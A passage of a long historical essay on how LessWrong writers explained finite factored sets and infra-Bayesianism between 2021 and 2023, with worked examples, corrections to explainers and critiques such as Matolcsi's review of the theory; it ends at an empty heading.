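Other comments led to corrections. Wache had miscalculated the probability that the bits match as one in nine. She had also argued that any hidden common cause must be a function of X and Y, because X and Y describe the whole set of worlds. A commenter gave the counterexample of a house from which one might see smoke and hear screams. A fire could cause both, but one couldn't tell for certain from these whether there was a fire. Wache agreed that her argument was wrong and replaced it.

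Kave's doubt about causation is harder to judge. Garrabrant had said in his talk that he would use "causal" and "temporal" interchangeably, so Wache was following Garrabrant's usage. But the words aren't equivalent in the grue example. One can say that an object's colour comes before its grueness, because the definition of grueness uses colour, but it would be odd to say that the colour causes it. Causal claims also usually imply something about what would happen if somebody intervened to change a variable. The theory had no standard account of interventions when Wache wrote, and a LessWrong user had asked for one that March.

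Garrabrant wanted explanations to move away from Pearl. In a discussion of the theory, he guessed that a long introduction for specialists might start from Pearl's graphs but would eventually drop them all. This preference about teaching doesn't make Wache's comparison wrong. Some readers needed the comparison, including one who kept going back to Pearl's diagrams after thinking about factored sets for a year or two.

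Wache thanked Garrabrant for feedback, but he isn't known to have publicly endorsed or corrected her post. The two comments on its Alignment Forum version are by kave and Ben Pace.

### A summary of the summary

A newsletter then summarised Wache's post. It described factored sets as a new way of representing causality that seemed "more capable than Pearlian causality" and suggested they might help people build AI systems whose inner workings are easier to interpret.

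Wache objected in a comment under the newsletter that the theory wasn't about interpretability, and that the summary made the post sound as if it had introduced factored sets, when it was "just a distillation of existing work". The comment is in her list of comments on the forum, which identifies her as its author. She proposed a replacement that called factored sets a reframing of causality, useful for talking about agents embedded in their environment and about decision theory. The newsletter's writer adopted it in both the public edition and the forum version.

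The writer said they had linked the theory to interpretability to give it some context, because Wache wrote little about its uses in her post. Wache had written that she hadn't looked closely at applications to alignment. Garrabrant listed several in his talk, but the writer was working from Wache's post and guessed at one.

The claim about being "more capable" has a similar origin. Wache had written that factored sets can do things that Pearl's graphs can't. Garrabrant had said that too, but had added that Pearl can sometimes infer an order that factored sets can't, because Pearl assumes more about the variables. Wache left out that qualification, and the newsletter turned the remaining claim into a general ranking. Her replacement text dropped the ranking, though her comment didn't discuss it.

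### Mayer's reformulation

One of Wache's readers asked how to find the right factorisation. She answered that any distribution that fits one model also fits infinitely many others, and that a formal procedure for finding causal relationships probably existed, but she didn't know whether anyone had written it up. Matthias G. Mayer proved in his bachelor's thesis, *Causality with Deterministic Relationships*, that such a procedure exists. He presented it on LessWrong in July 2023, in a post called *A reformulation of Finite Factored Sets*.

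Garrabrant begins with a set of worlds and looks for partitions that factorise it. Mayer's reformulation begins with the factors, which can be any finite sets, and forms the worlds by taking every combination of one element from each. Variables are then functions of these combinations, whereas Garrabrant treats them as partitions. In the example of the two bits, one factor could be {0, 1} and another {same, different}, and the second bit is a function of both. Kumar had suggested thinking in terms of functions two years earlier, though there is no evidence that Mayer got the idea from him.

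If Mayer had stopped there, he would have written a good explainer. But he also proved results that Garrabrant's paper doesn't contain:

- **Decidability.** Garrabrant had left open whether any procedure can always determine, in finite time, what a collection of orthogonality facts implies about time. Trying the models one by one could go on forever. Mayer proved that such a procedure exists.
- **Pearl's diagrams.** Mayer showed how to convert any of Pearl's diagrams into factors. Pearl's graphical test for conditional independence, d-separation, then gives the same answers as conditional orthogonality. Kehrenberg had checked this by hand in three cases.
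- **Interventions.** Mayer defined what it means to intervene on a variable and proved that the resulting probabilities agree with Pearl's.

He also spelled out how the fundamental theorem can justify inferring orthogonality from observed independence, the step Wache's readers had questioned. The thesis therefore contributes something new, even though the post's title and the first sentence of the abstract describe a restatement. The post's only comment congratulates Mayer and calls it "fantastic work". That would be a strong endorsement if Garrabrant wrote it, but the commenter's identity isn't clear.

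The thesis covered infinite sets only without conditioning. With a continuous quantity such as height, any exact value usually has probability zero, so one can't condition on it simply by restricting attention to the worlds where it occurs. Mayer solved this in 2024 by letting the history vary from one outcome to another and ignoring exceptions of total probability zero. Garrabrant had suspected that the fundamental theorem would fail for infinitely many factors. Mayer's version allows any number, although it restricts the probability distributions considered. Garrabrant, Wache, Mayer and others published *Factored space models* in December 2024.

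## Explainers recruited for infra-Bayesianism, 2022

The people who explained infra-Bayesianism in 2021 did so on their own initiative. In an advertisement on LessWrong on 23 March 2022, Abram Demski offered to pay someone for similar work. He wrote it in the first person, but LessWrong's *Careers* (2020), a topic page that members have updated since, lists Kosoy and Appel as co-authors. Kosoy and Appel originated the theory, so they were recruiting someone to explain their own work.

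Demski based his case for the job on the difference between predicting well and deciding well. Standard Bayesian decision theory can limit how badly an agent predicts, and so can logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted. He thought it was hard to use either one to limit the losses from an agent's decisions, which matter more for safety, and that infra-Bayesianism offered a systematic way to do it. But readers kept giving up on the posts about infra-Bayesianism, and even he wasn't yet fluent in the theory.

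The job was to write explanations and teaching material, not to extend the theory. According to Kosoy's list of forum posts, four weeks later she advertised separately for a mathematician to work on her research programme.

A day after the advertisement appeared, Morgan Rogers shared it on a chat server for category theorists (*Infrabayesianism*, 2022). Rogers had no personal stake in the theory but thought the server's members might find flaws in its abstractions.

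Commenters on the advertisement had different ideas about what would help. One, a mathematician by training, had given up on the posts and was no longer sure they were worth the effort, so he or she thought the pay would matter. Another guessed that a few hundred hours of such work might cost $50,000 to $100,000. Several people discussed prizes, but one doubted that anyone would start a long, difficult project on the chance that a judge would like the result. The most specific request was for a self-contained article of 5 to 15 pages that would give up some generality and fall between the informal summaries and the full sequence.

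The one-word reply confirmed that somebody got the job, but not who got it or what they produced, so we can't safely credit any of the 2022 explainers to the advertisement. Thomas Larsen links to the advertisement in his introduction but doesn't say that the introduction resulted from it, and the videos and exercises came from a summer fellowship.

### A correction under the advertisement

One reader of the advertisement still didn't know "what an inframeasure actually is in words" and guessed it might be a Bayesian model whose possibilities were Bayesian agents. This guess can't be right, because such a model averages out to a single distribution.

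The reply probably came from Demski, since its writer compared the theory with logical induction much as the advertisement had. It is a very good short account. The writer put the imprecise hypotheses inside a prior and explained that if they are learnable and there aren't too many, the agent eventually does as well as one that had relied on the right hypothesis from the start. The writer made the role of the prior clearer in a few sentences than either of that spring's full-length introductions did.

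The same writer claimed that people working with sets of distributions had never found a good rule for updating them, and that infra-Bayesianism needed such a rule for its guarantees. Kosoy, who almost certainly wrote the reply, corrected the first claim and doubted the second.

The history supports her first claim. Kovach (2021) describes Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1989 model of choice, in which a decision maker holds a set of probability distributions and judges each option by its worst expected utility. They have no single obvious way to respond to evidence. One well-known procedure conditions every distribution in the set separately. Another keeps only the distributions that gave the evidence the highest probability, then conditions those.

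Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1993 work also contains the rule that Kosoy had in mind. To compare two actions after an observation, the agent holds fixed what it would have received without that observation and asks which complete plan looked better beforehand. In the coin game of 2020, this means fixing the answer on tails and comparing the two answers on heads. The fixed part corresponds to the off-branch value, which Kosoy and Appel store as a number attached to each measure. Gilboa and Schmeidler instead worked directly with an ordering of actions.

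Kosoy wrote only that she wasn't sure about the second claim. She had recently proved regret bounds for a class of problems called linear bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and tries to learn which one gives the most reward. In the general case, her bound on the total shortfall, or regret, after n rounds grew roughly as the square root of n. Ignoring constants, that is a shortfall of 100 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round, and the average keeps falling as n grows. When the best action beat the others by a clear margin, the bound grew only as the logarithm of n.

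This early work on learning seemed to need a class of infradistributions even narrower than credal sets. Other parts of her research seemed to need a broader class, and she didn't yet know how to reconcile the two. An explainer that covers only credal sets may therefore lose less than the 2020 posts suggest, as long as it doesn't use credal sets to explain updating.

The writer of the short account left it unchanged. It still has a gap in square brackets where it should explain why not to update each distribution separately, so readers have to find the reason in Kosoy's reply.

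### Distillers and distillations

John Wentworth published *Call For Distillers* on 4 April, twelve days after the advertisement. He thought that many technical alignment researchers were bad or mediocre at writing up their ideas, and that even the better ones lost time to it. He had published one of his own posts about two months after working out the rough mathematics, and still didn't think the explanation was very good.

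Wentworth described two roles. An independent distiller picks published research and explains it, as Rob Miles does in his YouTube videos. An adjunct distiller works with a particular researcher or team, as Mark Xu had done with Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano. A commenter pointed out that the infra-Bayesianism job was an adjunct role. Wentworth thought the scarce skills for independent work would be inventing new examples and finding the intuitive story behind a piece of mathematics.

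Spencer Becker Kahn questioned whether distilling was a separate activity. He thought that explaining is an ordinary part of research in a field that advances through argument, clarification and retraction, and that words such as "writing" and "teaching" would be enough. Another commenter, who had spent months writing explanations, suspected they had learned more from the work than any reader would.

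A later review of Wentworth's post took up the same problem, after what the reviewer called a wave of distillation projects on the forum. Some were great, but many were "kinda meh", and the reviewer had begun to flinch at seeing "distillation" in a title. Most of the writers weren't yet skilled, because people naturally write explanations as part of learning a subject. The reviewer noted that Wentworth had asked for distillers, but contests and training programmes had mostly produced distillations. Wentworth had told people to invest in the skills, so this isn't a criticism of his argument. The two introductions to infra-Bayesianism from that spring are fair examples of the problem, although one is much more useful than the other.

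### Kirchner's update rule

In *Elementary Infra-Bayesianism* (2022), Jan Kirchner set out to explain part of the theory with pictures and high-school mathematics. He joked that engaging with Kosoy's work was a rite of passage in AI safety, and held that people who can't explain something don't understand it. He admitted that he had read the originators' motivation for the update rule at least twice and still didn't understand the first part.

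In Kirchner's example, someone is looking for a phone in a dark room. A vague idea of where it might be is the prior, a blinking red light is the evidence, and the two combine into a better guess. He then supposed that the searcher had two different bell curves for the phone's position and no probabilities to assign to them. The light makes some positions much less likely than others but doesn't completely rule out any, so this example shows, as the coin game doesn't, that evidence in the theory can be a matter of degree.

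Kirchner never put the two curves inside a larger prior over hypotheses. His searcher is someone who can't or won't assign probabilities, and he admitted in a footnote that he didn't see why one couldn't always pick an uninformative prior. Kosoy's answer to Filan, that the average of the set gives definite predictions the agent has no grounds for, would have helped him.

His treatment of the off-branch value has a more serious fault. Kirchner introduced the function g in the update rule as how much the searcher cares about regions that the evidence has made unlikely. He first set g to 0, which gave him something close to Bayes' theorem applied to each curve. He then set it to 1 because the red light might be somebody's nose, so a mistake might be disastrous. The curve that had predicted the light badly now gained a lot of mass. Kirchner concluded that this was a very cautious strategy, suited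 to rare catastrophes but easily upset by noise.

In Kosoy and Appel's theory, g is the utility that the agent gets in the outcomes the evidence counts against. Setting it to 1 means that everything would have gone as well as possible there. The effect on decisions is the reverse of what Kirchner described, and two numbers from the 2020 posts are enough to show it. Suppose one distribution gave the observation a probability of 0.5 and another gave it 0.01. Let u₁ and u₂ be the expected utility of some action from now on, according to each of them. After the update and the usual rescaling, the agent takes the lower of these two values:

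| Off-branch utility | Distribution that gave 0.5 | Distribution that gave 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| g = 0 | 50u₁ | u₂ |
| g = 1 | u₁ | 0.98 + 0.02u₂ |

Suppose a bold action has u₁ = 0.9 and u₂ = 0.1, and a safe one has u₁ = 0.5 and u₂ = 0.6. When g is 0, the bold action scores 0.1 and the safe one 0.6, so the distribution that predicted badly determines the choice. When g is 1, the bold action scores 0.9 and the safe one 0.5. The distribution that predicted badly now has a value of at least 0.98 whatever the agent does, so it is almost never the worst case, and the agent behaves nearly as if it had discarded that distribution.

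Kirchner apparently treated mass as credibility. That works for a Bayesian, but a distribution whose values are high has less influence on an agent that minimises. He also added the constant b to the curve as extra density, although b should stay the same whatever reward the agent receives next.

Kirchner made a related slip in a footnote, which says that the number used for rescaling is the lower of the two probabilities of the evidence for both settings of g. When g is 1, it is the higher one. In the example above, the agent divides by 0.5 when g is 1 and by 0.01 under the other setting.

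The first reader to comment had upvoted the post because distillations are important, but came away "much more confused". The reader couldn't tell what kind of object g was or how it related to anything else. Kirchner agreed that the post was unclear on these points. He had derived the equations in scattered notes, and had left out the measure theory to keep the post from becoming a slog. He hoped to edit the post to set readers' expectations better, but did not promise to change the argument. Neither originator is known to have corrected the post.

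He omitted the Nirvana trick, saying that he would like to get a better grasp of it.

### Larsen's worked decisions

Thomas Larsen's *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation: Realizability and Decision Theory* followed on 26 May. It comes closest to the article Demski's commenter asked for. It is self-contained, starts from a world of two bits, and goes far enough for readers to calculate some decisions themselves.

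Larsen used the two bits to show what goes wrong without realizability. In the example, an agent considers the worlds 00, 01 and 10 but gives 11 a probability of zero, and 11 is the real world. When the agent sees that the first bit is 1, it becomes certain that the second bit is 0. More evidence of the same kind can't correct this, because the agent has already ruled out 11.

His argument that real agents are always in this position is weaker. He wrote that an agent can't contain a model of the world, because the world contains the agent and the model would have to be at least as big as the whole agent. A commenter objected that some programs, called quines, can hold a complete description of themselves. An agent could likewise store a description of a world that includes itself, if that world is regular enough to compress.

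The objection is correct, but it only weakens the argument from size. Kosoy's argument to Filan was about how hard the world is to compute, and a self-description doesn't let an agent calculate its own future behaviour faster than by living through it. Larsen also made this argument in a separate passage, which would have been enough on its own, noting that a fast program can't use a slow one as a component.

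Larsen then explained why being unsure is different from believing in a fair coin. Filan gave a good example in an interview published that April, AXRP's *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). A Bayesian who treats unknown bits as fair coin flips is certain that about half of them will be 1 in the long run. If only a third are, the Bayesian assigned the truth zero probability, but a set of distributions can still include it. Kosoy agreed with the example.

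Larsen's definitions contain several slips. He called any convex set of distributions an infradistribution, without mentioning that this is a special case. For an agent that knows the first bit is 1, he gave the set of distributions in which the second bit is 1. His formula for "all the odd bits are 0" is also too loose, because it only requires every sequence with positive probability to have zeros in the odd places. If the bits are independent fair coin flips, no infinite sequence has positive probability, so the formula wrongly includes this distribution. The sentence beside the formula describes the set correctly, and the formula should have required the odd bits to be 0 with probability 1.

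### Does the set contain nearly everything?

Larsen's decision rule picks the policy with the best worst case over a set of environments, but his post doesn't explain where the set comes from. One reader was "quite confused" by this. If the set contained every possible environment, the agent would act as if it lived in the worst possible world and do some crazy things. The reader also asked whether the set contains every distribution consistent with the agent's observations, which would be nearly all distributions.

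Larsen gave two answers that don't fit together well. He first wrote that the agent has no credences over worlds, only a set of worlds. He later wrote that the agent has a collection of hypotheses, each with a probability, and that each hypothesis is a set of measures with an extra term for off-branch utility. The second answer is correct, and it includes both the prior and the off-branch value, neither of which his post explains. But he then agreed, adding "(I think)", that the set contains almost all distributions because the agent has no way to rule them out.

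His two-bit world shows why this is wrong. The distributions over its four worlds form a tetrahedron, with one corner for each world. The hypothesis that the first bit is 1 allows only the distributions over 10 and 11, which form a single edge. An edge has no volume, so this hypothesis excludes almost every distribution, which makes it useful. A prior can also include a hypothesis that excludes nothing, but an agent with only that hypothesis would be as helpless as the reader feared.

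The reader pointed out the post's most important omission in the first few comments, and Larsen's reply supplied half of what was missing. Neither Kosoy nor Appel is known to have joined the discussion. Anyone who reads the post without the comments will still think the agent has one set and no prior, as readers of Shimi's informal account did.

### Transparent boxes, with all sixteen cases

The strongest part of Larsen's post is its treatment of decision theory. He applied the Nirvana trick to Newcomb's problem correctly, and a reader asked whether the result differed from evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news about the world. An evidential agent that gives no credence to wrong predictions also takes one box. Larsen agreed that the two coincide there, but pointed to counterfactual mugging, where an evidential agent refuses to pay because it no longer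 counts the branch the coin flip ruled out.

He also worked through the version with transparent boxes, which Kosoy had only described to Filan in words. One box always holds $1. The other holds $100 if the predictor expects that the agent would take only that box if it were full. A policy specifies how many boxes to take if the $100 box is empty and how many if it is full, so "2/1" means taking two boxes if it is empty and one if it is full. The predictor can expect any of the four policies, and the agent gets an infinite reward if it visibly contradicts the prediction.

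| Policy | Expects 1/1 | Expects 1/2 | Expects 2/1 | Expects 2/2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | infinite | 0 |
| 1/2 | infinite | 0 | infinite | infinite | 0 |
| 2/1 | 100 | infinite | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 2/2 | infinite | infinite | infinite | 1 | 1 |

The agent is indifferent between 2/1 and 2/2, although a good predictor would give $100 for 2/1 and $1 for 2/2. This is because nothing in the 2/1 row exposes a predictor that wrongly expects 2/2. Larsen correctly identified this as a failure of pseudocausality. In the text around the table, he listed 1/2 among the policies that guarantee $100, but he meant 2/1. A predictor leaves the box empty for 1/2, so the agent gets nothing.

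Larsen then added noise, as Kosoy had suggested to Filan. If the predictor fills or empties the box wrongly 1 percent of the time, only the correct predictions remain as worst cases. The expected payoffs are then $99.01 for 2/1, $99 for 1/1, $2 for 2/2 and $1.01 for 1/2, so the agent chooses 2/1. Larsen assumed an error rate of at most 1 percent, but 2/1 remains the best policy up to about 49.7 percent. Readers who found Kosoy's spoken explanation of the noise hard to follow could check it line by line in Larsen's version.

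Larsen's agent chooses its whole policy in advance, so he could leave out updating without making any of these decisions wrong. One reader, who hadn't looked deeper into the theory because of the mathematics, said infradistributions now felt "really intuitive", rather like probabilities given as intervals.

### A summer of videos

Jack Parker and Connall Garrod made their video series during a 2022 summer research fellowship run by SERI, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, with Appel as their mentor. They reported about 400 hours of combined work to understand the theory and another 320 to write, shoot and edit the videos.

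Parker and Garrod made the series for people who wanted to know what infra-Bayesianism was and how it might help with alignment, and for those who would go on to the technical material. The first four videos cover preliminaries so that viewers should never have to look up a term. They chose video because few people were using it to teach alignment. Parker also liked to see and hear the people whose posts he was reading.

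The makers say Kosoy checked parts five to eight for accuracy. They accepted responsibility for any remaining mistakes and didn't record what she had changed. Their statement is better evidence than Shimi's thanks for feedback, because it specifies who checked which parts and for what purpose, but it is still only their own account. It also doesn't cover the four preliminary videos, though they could ask Appel questions.

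An early commenter expected the series to become the standard place to send newcomers, and wondered whether its score on LessWrong was low then because readers there weren't interested in video.

One video covers PreDCA, Kosoy's proposal for an AI that would work out which people it is meant to serve and what they want. Parker and Garrod included it as an example of how one might use the theory to design a safe system. They warned that Kosoy was changing the proposal so quickly that parts of the video might be out of date by the time people watched it.

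Martín Soto also wrote an account of PreDCA that year. Explaining PreDCA mainly requires showing how the AI would identify its users and infer their goals. A writer can do that well without explaining the prior, the update rule or the Nirvana trick, so such an account doesn't replace an introduction to infra-Bayesianism.

### Rebuilding the theory from exercises

Appel thought the existing posts, including his own, didn't do enough for people who wanted to prove their own results, because they could learn only so much by reading. On 1 September 2022, Appel, Parker and Garrod published *Infra-Exercises, Part 1*, a problem sheet that guides readers through inventing most of the basic theory. It was modelled on Garrabrant's exercises on fixed points. The sheet isn't an outside explainer, because its lead author is one of the theory's originators.

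Appel had drafted the problems earlier, but he couldn't judge their difficulty until somebody worked through all of them. Parker, Garrod and Larsen did this as part of the fellowship project and added definitions, proof sketches and commentary. Several others, most prominently Viktoria Malyasova, tested the problems and supplied solutions.

The problems start with functions of one number, x, and lead to what Appel called the fundamental theorem of inframeasures. Readers first prove what Shimi had shown in a picture, that a continuous concave function is the lower edge of all the straight lines that lie on or above it. They then add the conditions that the function isn't negative at zero, never falls as x rises, and never changes faster than x does.

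Every line above such a function has a constant of zero or more and a slope between 0 and 1. A line with a negative slope would eventually drop below the function on the right, because the function never falls, and a line with a slope above 1 would drop below it on the left, because the function never rises that steeply. For example, the function that equals x up to 0.5 and then stays level is the lower edge of a set of lines that includes x, 0.5 and 0.25 + 0.5x.

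The later problems replace the number x with a utility function over many outcomes. The slope of a line becomes a measure, and its constant becomes the b in Kosoy and Appel's pairs. It follows that any rule for valuing payoffs that meets these conditions gives the lowest value over some set of such pairs. The 2020 posts introduced Murphy as an assumption and had to persuade readers to accept it. In these problems, an agent that merely likes to hedge acts as if it expected the worst. One reader who had posted a long set of solutions wrote "Oh hey, worst case selection!" on reaching the last problem.

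Unlike the comments under the other explainers, those under *Infra-Exercises, Part 1* required readers to do some mathematics first. One reader contributed a shorter proof. Others pointed out that "convex" was more exact than "affine" for certain mixtures, that the definition of a greatest lower bound needed better wording, and that two problems had the same label.

One commenter worried that people without a mathematical background might "think they've proven something when they really haven't". The long set of solutions contains a mild example. In problem 4, the solver compares a value l(f) with a lower value p(f) and claims that 2p(f) − l(f) is less than zero. But if l(f) is 1.1 and p(f) is 1, it is 0.9. The proof still holds because this quantity only has to be less than p(f), but no reply in the thread mentions the mistake. Exercises reveal gaps in understanding that people don't notice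 when reading, though someone learning alone may still need another person to check the answers.

The sheet contains no prior over hypotheses, no updating and no Nirvana trick. Appel acknowledged that its theorem was some distance from much of the later work and said more sheets were on the way. The sequence's contents page lists only the first.

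## A prize, a critical review and new explanations, 2023

On 28 February 2023, Kosoy's mentee David Matolcsi published two posts about infra-Bayesianism. One was his critical review, for people deciding whether to study the theory. The other, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023), worked through the mathematics behind part of his verdict. The review has 109 points on LessWrong and the mathematical post has 9, so many more people seem to have welcomed his opinion than followed his reasons for it.

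### A mentee's verdict

Matolcsi, a pure mathematician, had applied to work with Kosoy because her programme was the closest to his training. He had met others who came to infra-Bayesianism for the same reason. In hindsight he compared himself to a man with only a hammer, desperate to find nails, and he thought newcomers should choose their topics differently. Kosoy, by contrast, did the mathematics, he thought, because she believed it was the best route to safe AI.

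The original posts open with large problems and continue with many formulas, so Matolcsi had assumed that the formulas solved most of the problems. He found mainly definitions, theory-building and conjectures. He looked for theorems in which an infra-Bayesian agent has some good property that AIXI lacks, and found very few. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, which considers every computable environment and gives more weight to those that a short program can produce. Matolcsi went through AIXI's known weaknesses one by one.

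| Weakness of AIXI | Matolcsi's view of infra-Bayesianism |
|---|---|
| Nobody can compute its prior, and it learns extremely slowly | Doesn't address this yet |
| Traps: some actions do permanent harm, and the agent can't find out which without trying them | Doesn't address this; it would take a separate theory |
| Realizability: no guarantees if the true environment isn't among its hypotheses | An improvement, but of unclear size |
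| Newcomb-like problems | Handles them well |

He granted that two people had done nearly all the work in a few years, and that Kosoy had never claimed one theory would solve everything. But a newcomer had little more than her hunch to rely on. He advised new researchers to pick a problem, try to build their own framework, and read the infra-Bayesian posts only after getting stuck.

Matolcsi also doubted that a theory of ideal agents would help with real ones. The case for such a theory is that strong systems approximate simple ideals. One can prove that perfect chess play never falls for a four-move checkmate, and then expect the same of AlphaZero and Kasparov without studying their neurons. Matolcsi replied that Napoleon had goals and sometimes changed his mind on new evidence, but that no theory of optimisation would have helped the British generals predict him. He expected the first very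 powerful AI to be a similar collection of makeshift methods. This objection applies equally to ordinary Bayesian decision theory, so it is a reason to doubt the whole research programme rather than infra-Bayesianism in particular.

### What low regret guarantees

The mathematical post shows that an ordinary learner can do almost as well as the best policy in every environment it considers (low regret) and still behave absurdly in an environment outside that set.

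Suppose action X always gives a loss of 0 and action Y always gives a loss of 1. The agent considers only environments in which each observation depends solely on the latest action. Matolcsi gave it a policy of playing Y as long as the observations run 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and playing X for ever once the pattern breaks. If the observations are fair coin flips, the pattern has an even chance of breaking on each turn, so the agent loses about 2 over its entire life and its regret is negligible. But in an environment where the observations always follow the pattern, it plays Y for ever.

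Giving the agent more hypotheses doesn't remove the problem, because it recurs with a more complicated pattern. Matolcsi used the sequence with a 1 at every square-free position (one not divisible by any square larger than 1) and a 0 everywhere else. No finite machine of the kind he considered keeps producing this sequence for long. He agreed that no one had a reason to expect training to produce such a perverse policy. But he was asking what low regret guarantees, and an ordinary learner can have low regret and still follow such a policy.

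Infra-Bayesian hypotheses do better. Matolcsi called them "laws", which had replaced the name "belief functions", because each one limits what Murphy may do. In his example, playing Y still adds 1 to the loss, and each 1 observed adds 10. The perverse policy plays Y whenever it sees the square-free sequence. One law requires a 0 at every position divisible by 4 or 9 and lets Murphy choose the rest.

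Murphy could show a 1 at all the other positions, which make up two thirds of the total, and the agent would lose 6.67 a turn. Or Murphy could produce the square-free sequence, which has 1s at about 60.8 percent of positions. The agent would then lose 6.08 a turn from the 1s and another 1 from its foolish response, for a total of 7.08. Murphy prefers the second option, so the perverse policy does worse under this law than always playing X, and the low-regret requirement rules it out.

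The protection depends on the details of the law. If the agent had only the law that every fourth bit is 0, Murphy could show 1s three quarters of the time and make the agent lose 7.5 a turn. The square-free trick would then be a waste, the perverse policy would have no regret, and the guarantee would permit it. This supports Matolcsi's suspicion that an infra-Bayesian agent needs a very broad range of very detailed laws before its guarantees mean much.

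### The hot stove

His strongest technical objection concerns a simpler lesson, such as learning that a hot stove burns and not touching it again. A person who knows almost nothing about the world can still learn this, and one would hope that an agent whose hypotheses leave most of the world unspecified could too.

The guarantee doesn't ensure this, because it limits only the agent's total loss relative to the worst case the law allows. Suppose the agent has learned that the stove always burns. Then the rain stops and it finds a coin in its pocket, luck that none of its laws explains. The agent is now doing better than the worst case, so a policy that gives up this gain by touching the stove still has low regret.

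Someone had suggested adding laws such as "the stove always burns, and everything else costs me at most c per turn on average". Matolcsi asked what period the average covers. A fixed window, such as at least 35 good observations in every 100, fails in a world where good and bad spells keep getting longer. Averaging over the agent's whole lifetime also fails. The theory measures learning by making the agent ever more patient, so its lifetime has no fixed length, and a law that refers to that length can become impossible to learn. Under one such law, the stove burns the agent for the first half of its life and then turns things to gold. The agent can test this only by spending half its life getting burned. If the gold came after 10,000 burns instead, a patient enough agent could test the law.

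Evidently it was Kosoy who answered in the comments. She granted that a regret bound doesn't rule out touching the stove, but said that the natural algorithms that satisfy such bounds occasionally choose a hypothesis that the evidence still supports and follow the best policy for it. They would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis gave them a reason. She looked for a stronger requirement that would forbid it outright, but rejected her first proposal because two hypotheses can both be true without any one policy being best for both. She tentatively concluded that the agent may have to touch the stove now and then, because a rich enough prior always contains some way in which doing so might help.

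Matolcsi still thought the behaviour was weird, though perhaps unavoidable. They agreed on the mathematics, but nothing proved so far resolves his objection.

He was equally careful about the weaknesses of ordinary Bayesians. Filan's listeners had disagreed about whether a Bayesian with every computable hypothesis would learn that the even bits are all 0. He pointed to a theorem that Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane published in 2011, which shows that a version of this Bayesian does learn it. The case where each even bit is 0 with 80 percent probability was still open. Kosoy's favourite example therefore doesn't show that every Bayesian fails, although the one that succeeds has a prior that nobody can compute.

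### Is the Nirvana trick cheating?

One reader of the review disagreed with its praise for how the theory handles Newcomb's problem. The Nirvana trick gives certain cases infinite value so that they won't count as the worst case. The reader asked why those cases couldn't be crossed out by hand, and thought the theory only returned what its users had put in.

The person who answered mentioned having a forthcoming paper on infra-Bayesian bandits, so it was almost certainly Kosoy. She replied that newer versions of the theory don't need the infinite reward. Instead, a hypothesis can assign zero probability to everything that follows a wrong prediction, which is much like crossing the case out, but within the mathematics.

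Her main point was that the reader had overlooked learning. The usual decision theories assume the agent already knows how the game works. An ordinary reinforcement learner that plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly learns to take one box, but in some other repeated games of this kind it never reaches the best reward. An infra-Bayesian agent provably does, as long as the game is pseudocausal, meaning that nothing depends on what the agent would do in a situation with zero probability. This is a good answer, because crossing out cases by hand gives the right choice to someone who knows the rules but doesn't give an agent a way to learn them. She acknowledged that no one yet had an algorithm with a good regret bound for the most general class of these problems.

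Kosoy now leaned towards the view that agents shouldn't be expected to succeed at Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes when the predictor makes no mistakes. To succeed, an agent has to keep following a plan after seeing something its hypothesis rules out, but a learning agent that sees such a thing has to drop the hypothesis. The reader expected more of learning agents, but Kosoy suspected that an impossibility theorem ruled this out.

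She then corrected herself, after her spouse pointed out that the argument didn't apply to infra-Bayesian physicalism, a separate theory she had published in November 2021. In that theory, an agent's hypotheses describe the entire universe from the outside, and its goals concern which computations the universe runs. Such an agent would take one box in the repeated transparent game.

### Torture and ice cream

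Matolcsi thought physicalism dealt with the most interesting questions in Kosoy's programme, but he called it "a failed framework" because of its monotonicity principle, which prevents the agent from assigning a negative value to any computation. Such an agent would create people and torment them for eons to get an ice cream, because it values the ice cream and can't count the torment as bad.

In April 2023, in *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle*, he argued that ordinary infra-Bayesianism has the same problem if one accepts an ethical assumption. The assumption is that torturing many perfect copies of a person in exactly the same way is worse than torturing one, but less than proportionally worse. The badness might grow with the square root of the number of copies.

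Suppose that one such torture has a value of −1,000,000, that n identical ones have a value of −1,000,000 × √n, and that an ice cream has a value of 1. An agent is offered a deal in which a child gets an ice cream if the agent creates and tortures a new person. The agent knows nothing about the insides of quarks, so Murphy can fill them with a trillion copies of the same torture. One more copy then makes things worse by only 0.5, which is less than the value of the ice cream, so the agent takes the deal. Murphy wouldn't fill the quarks with copies of the ice cream, because that would be good for the agent.

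In the comments, someone who was again evidently Kosoy answered that this follows only if the agent's hypotheses leave open that anything might be running somewhere. Physicalism leaves this open so that its hypotheses behave well when an agent refines its picture of the world. She conjectured that this matters for learning but didn't know whether it was necessary.

The strength of her answer depends on the agent's prior over hypotheses. If the prior gives a probability of 1 percent to a hypothesis with no hidden copies, the agent would lose nearly 1,000,000 under that hypothesis by accepting the deal. Accepting would therefore lower its overall score by about 10,000, so it refuses. Matolcsi's argument works only if almost the whole prior consists of hypotheses that allow hidden copies. He had written that the agent assumes the worst about everything it has no information on, but this leaves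 out the probabilities the agent assigns to the hypotheses.

His case against physicalism is harder to answer. He said Kosoy's best defence was that the universe is probably finite, so an agent that builds a hell gives up the chance to build a heaven in the same place. He replied that the agent would still force the population of Earth into labour camps if this sped up the colonisation of space. Kosoy stressed that she wasn't proposing to build such an AI on her current assumptions. Work on the problem continued, with Marcus Ogren posting *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* on LessWrong in April 2025.

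Another commenter objected to Murphy in general. Random interference usually makes things worse, but not if they are already worse than chance. Someone who deliberately answers every question wrong on a test with five options per question scores 0, and scrambling the answers would raise the score towards 20 percent. The commenter suggested a Murphy who pushes every value towards what a thoroughly scrambled world would have. This is a fair criticism of Murphy as a description of bad luck. But Kosoy and Appel use the worst case to get a lower bound, and the bound still holds in such a world, even if it is far too low to be useful.

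### Wentworth's guess

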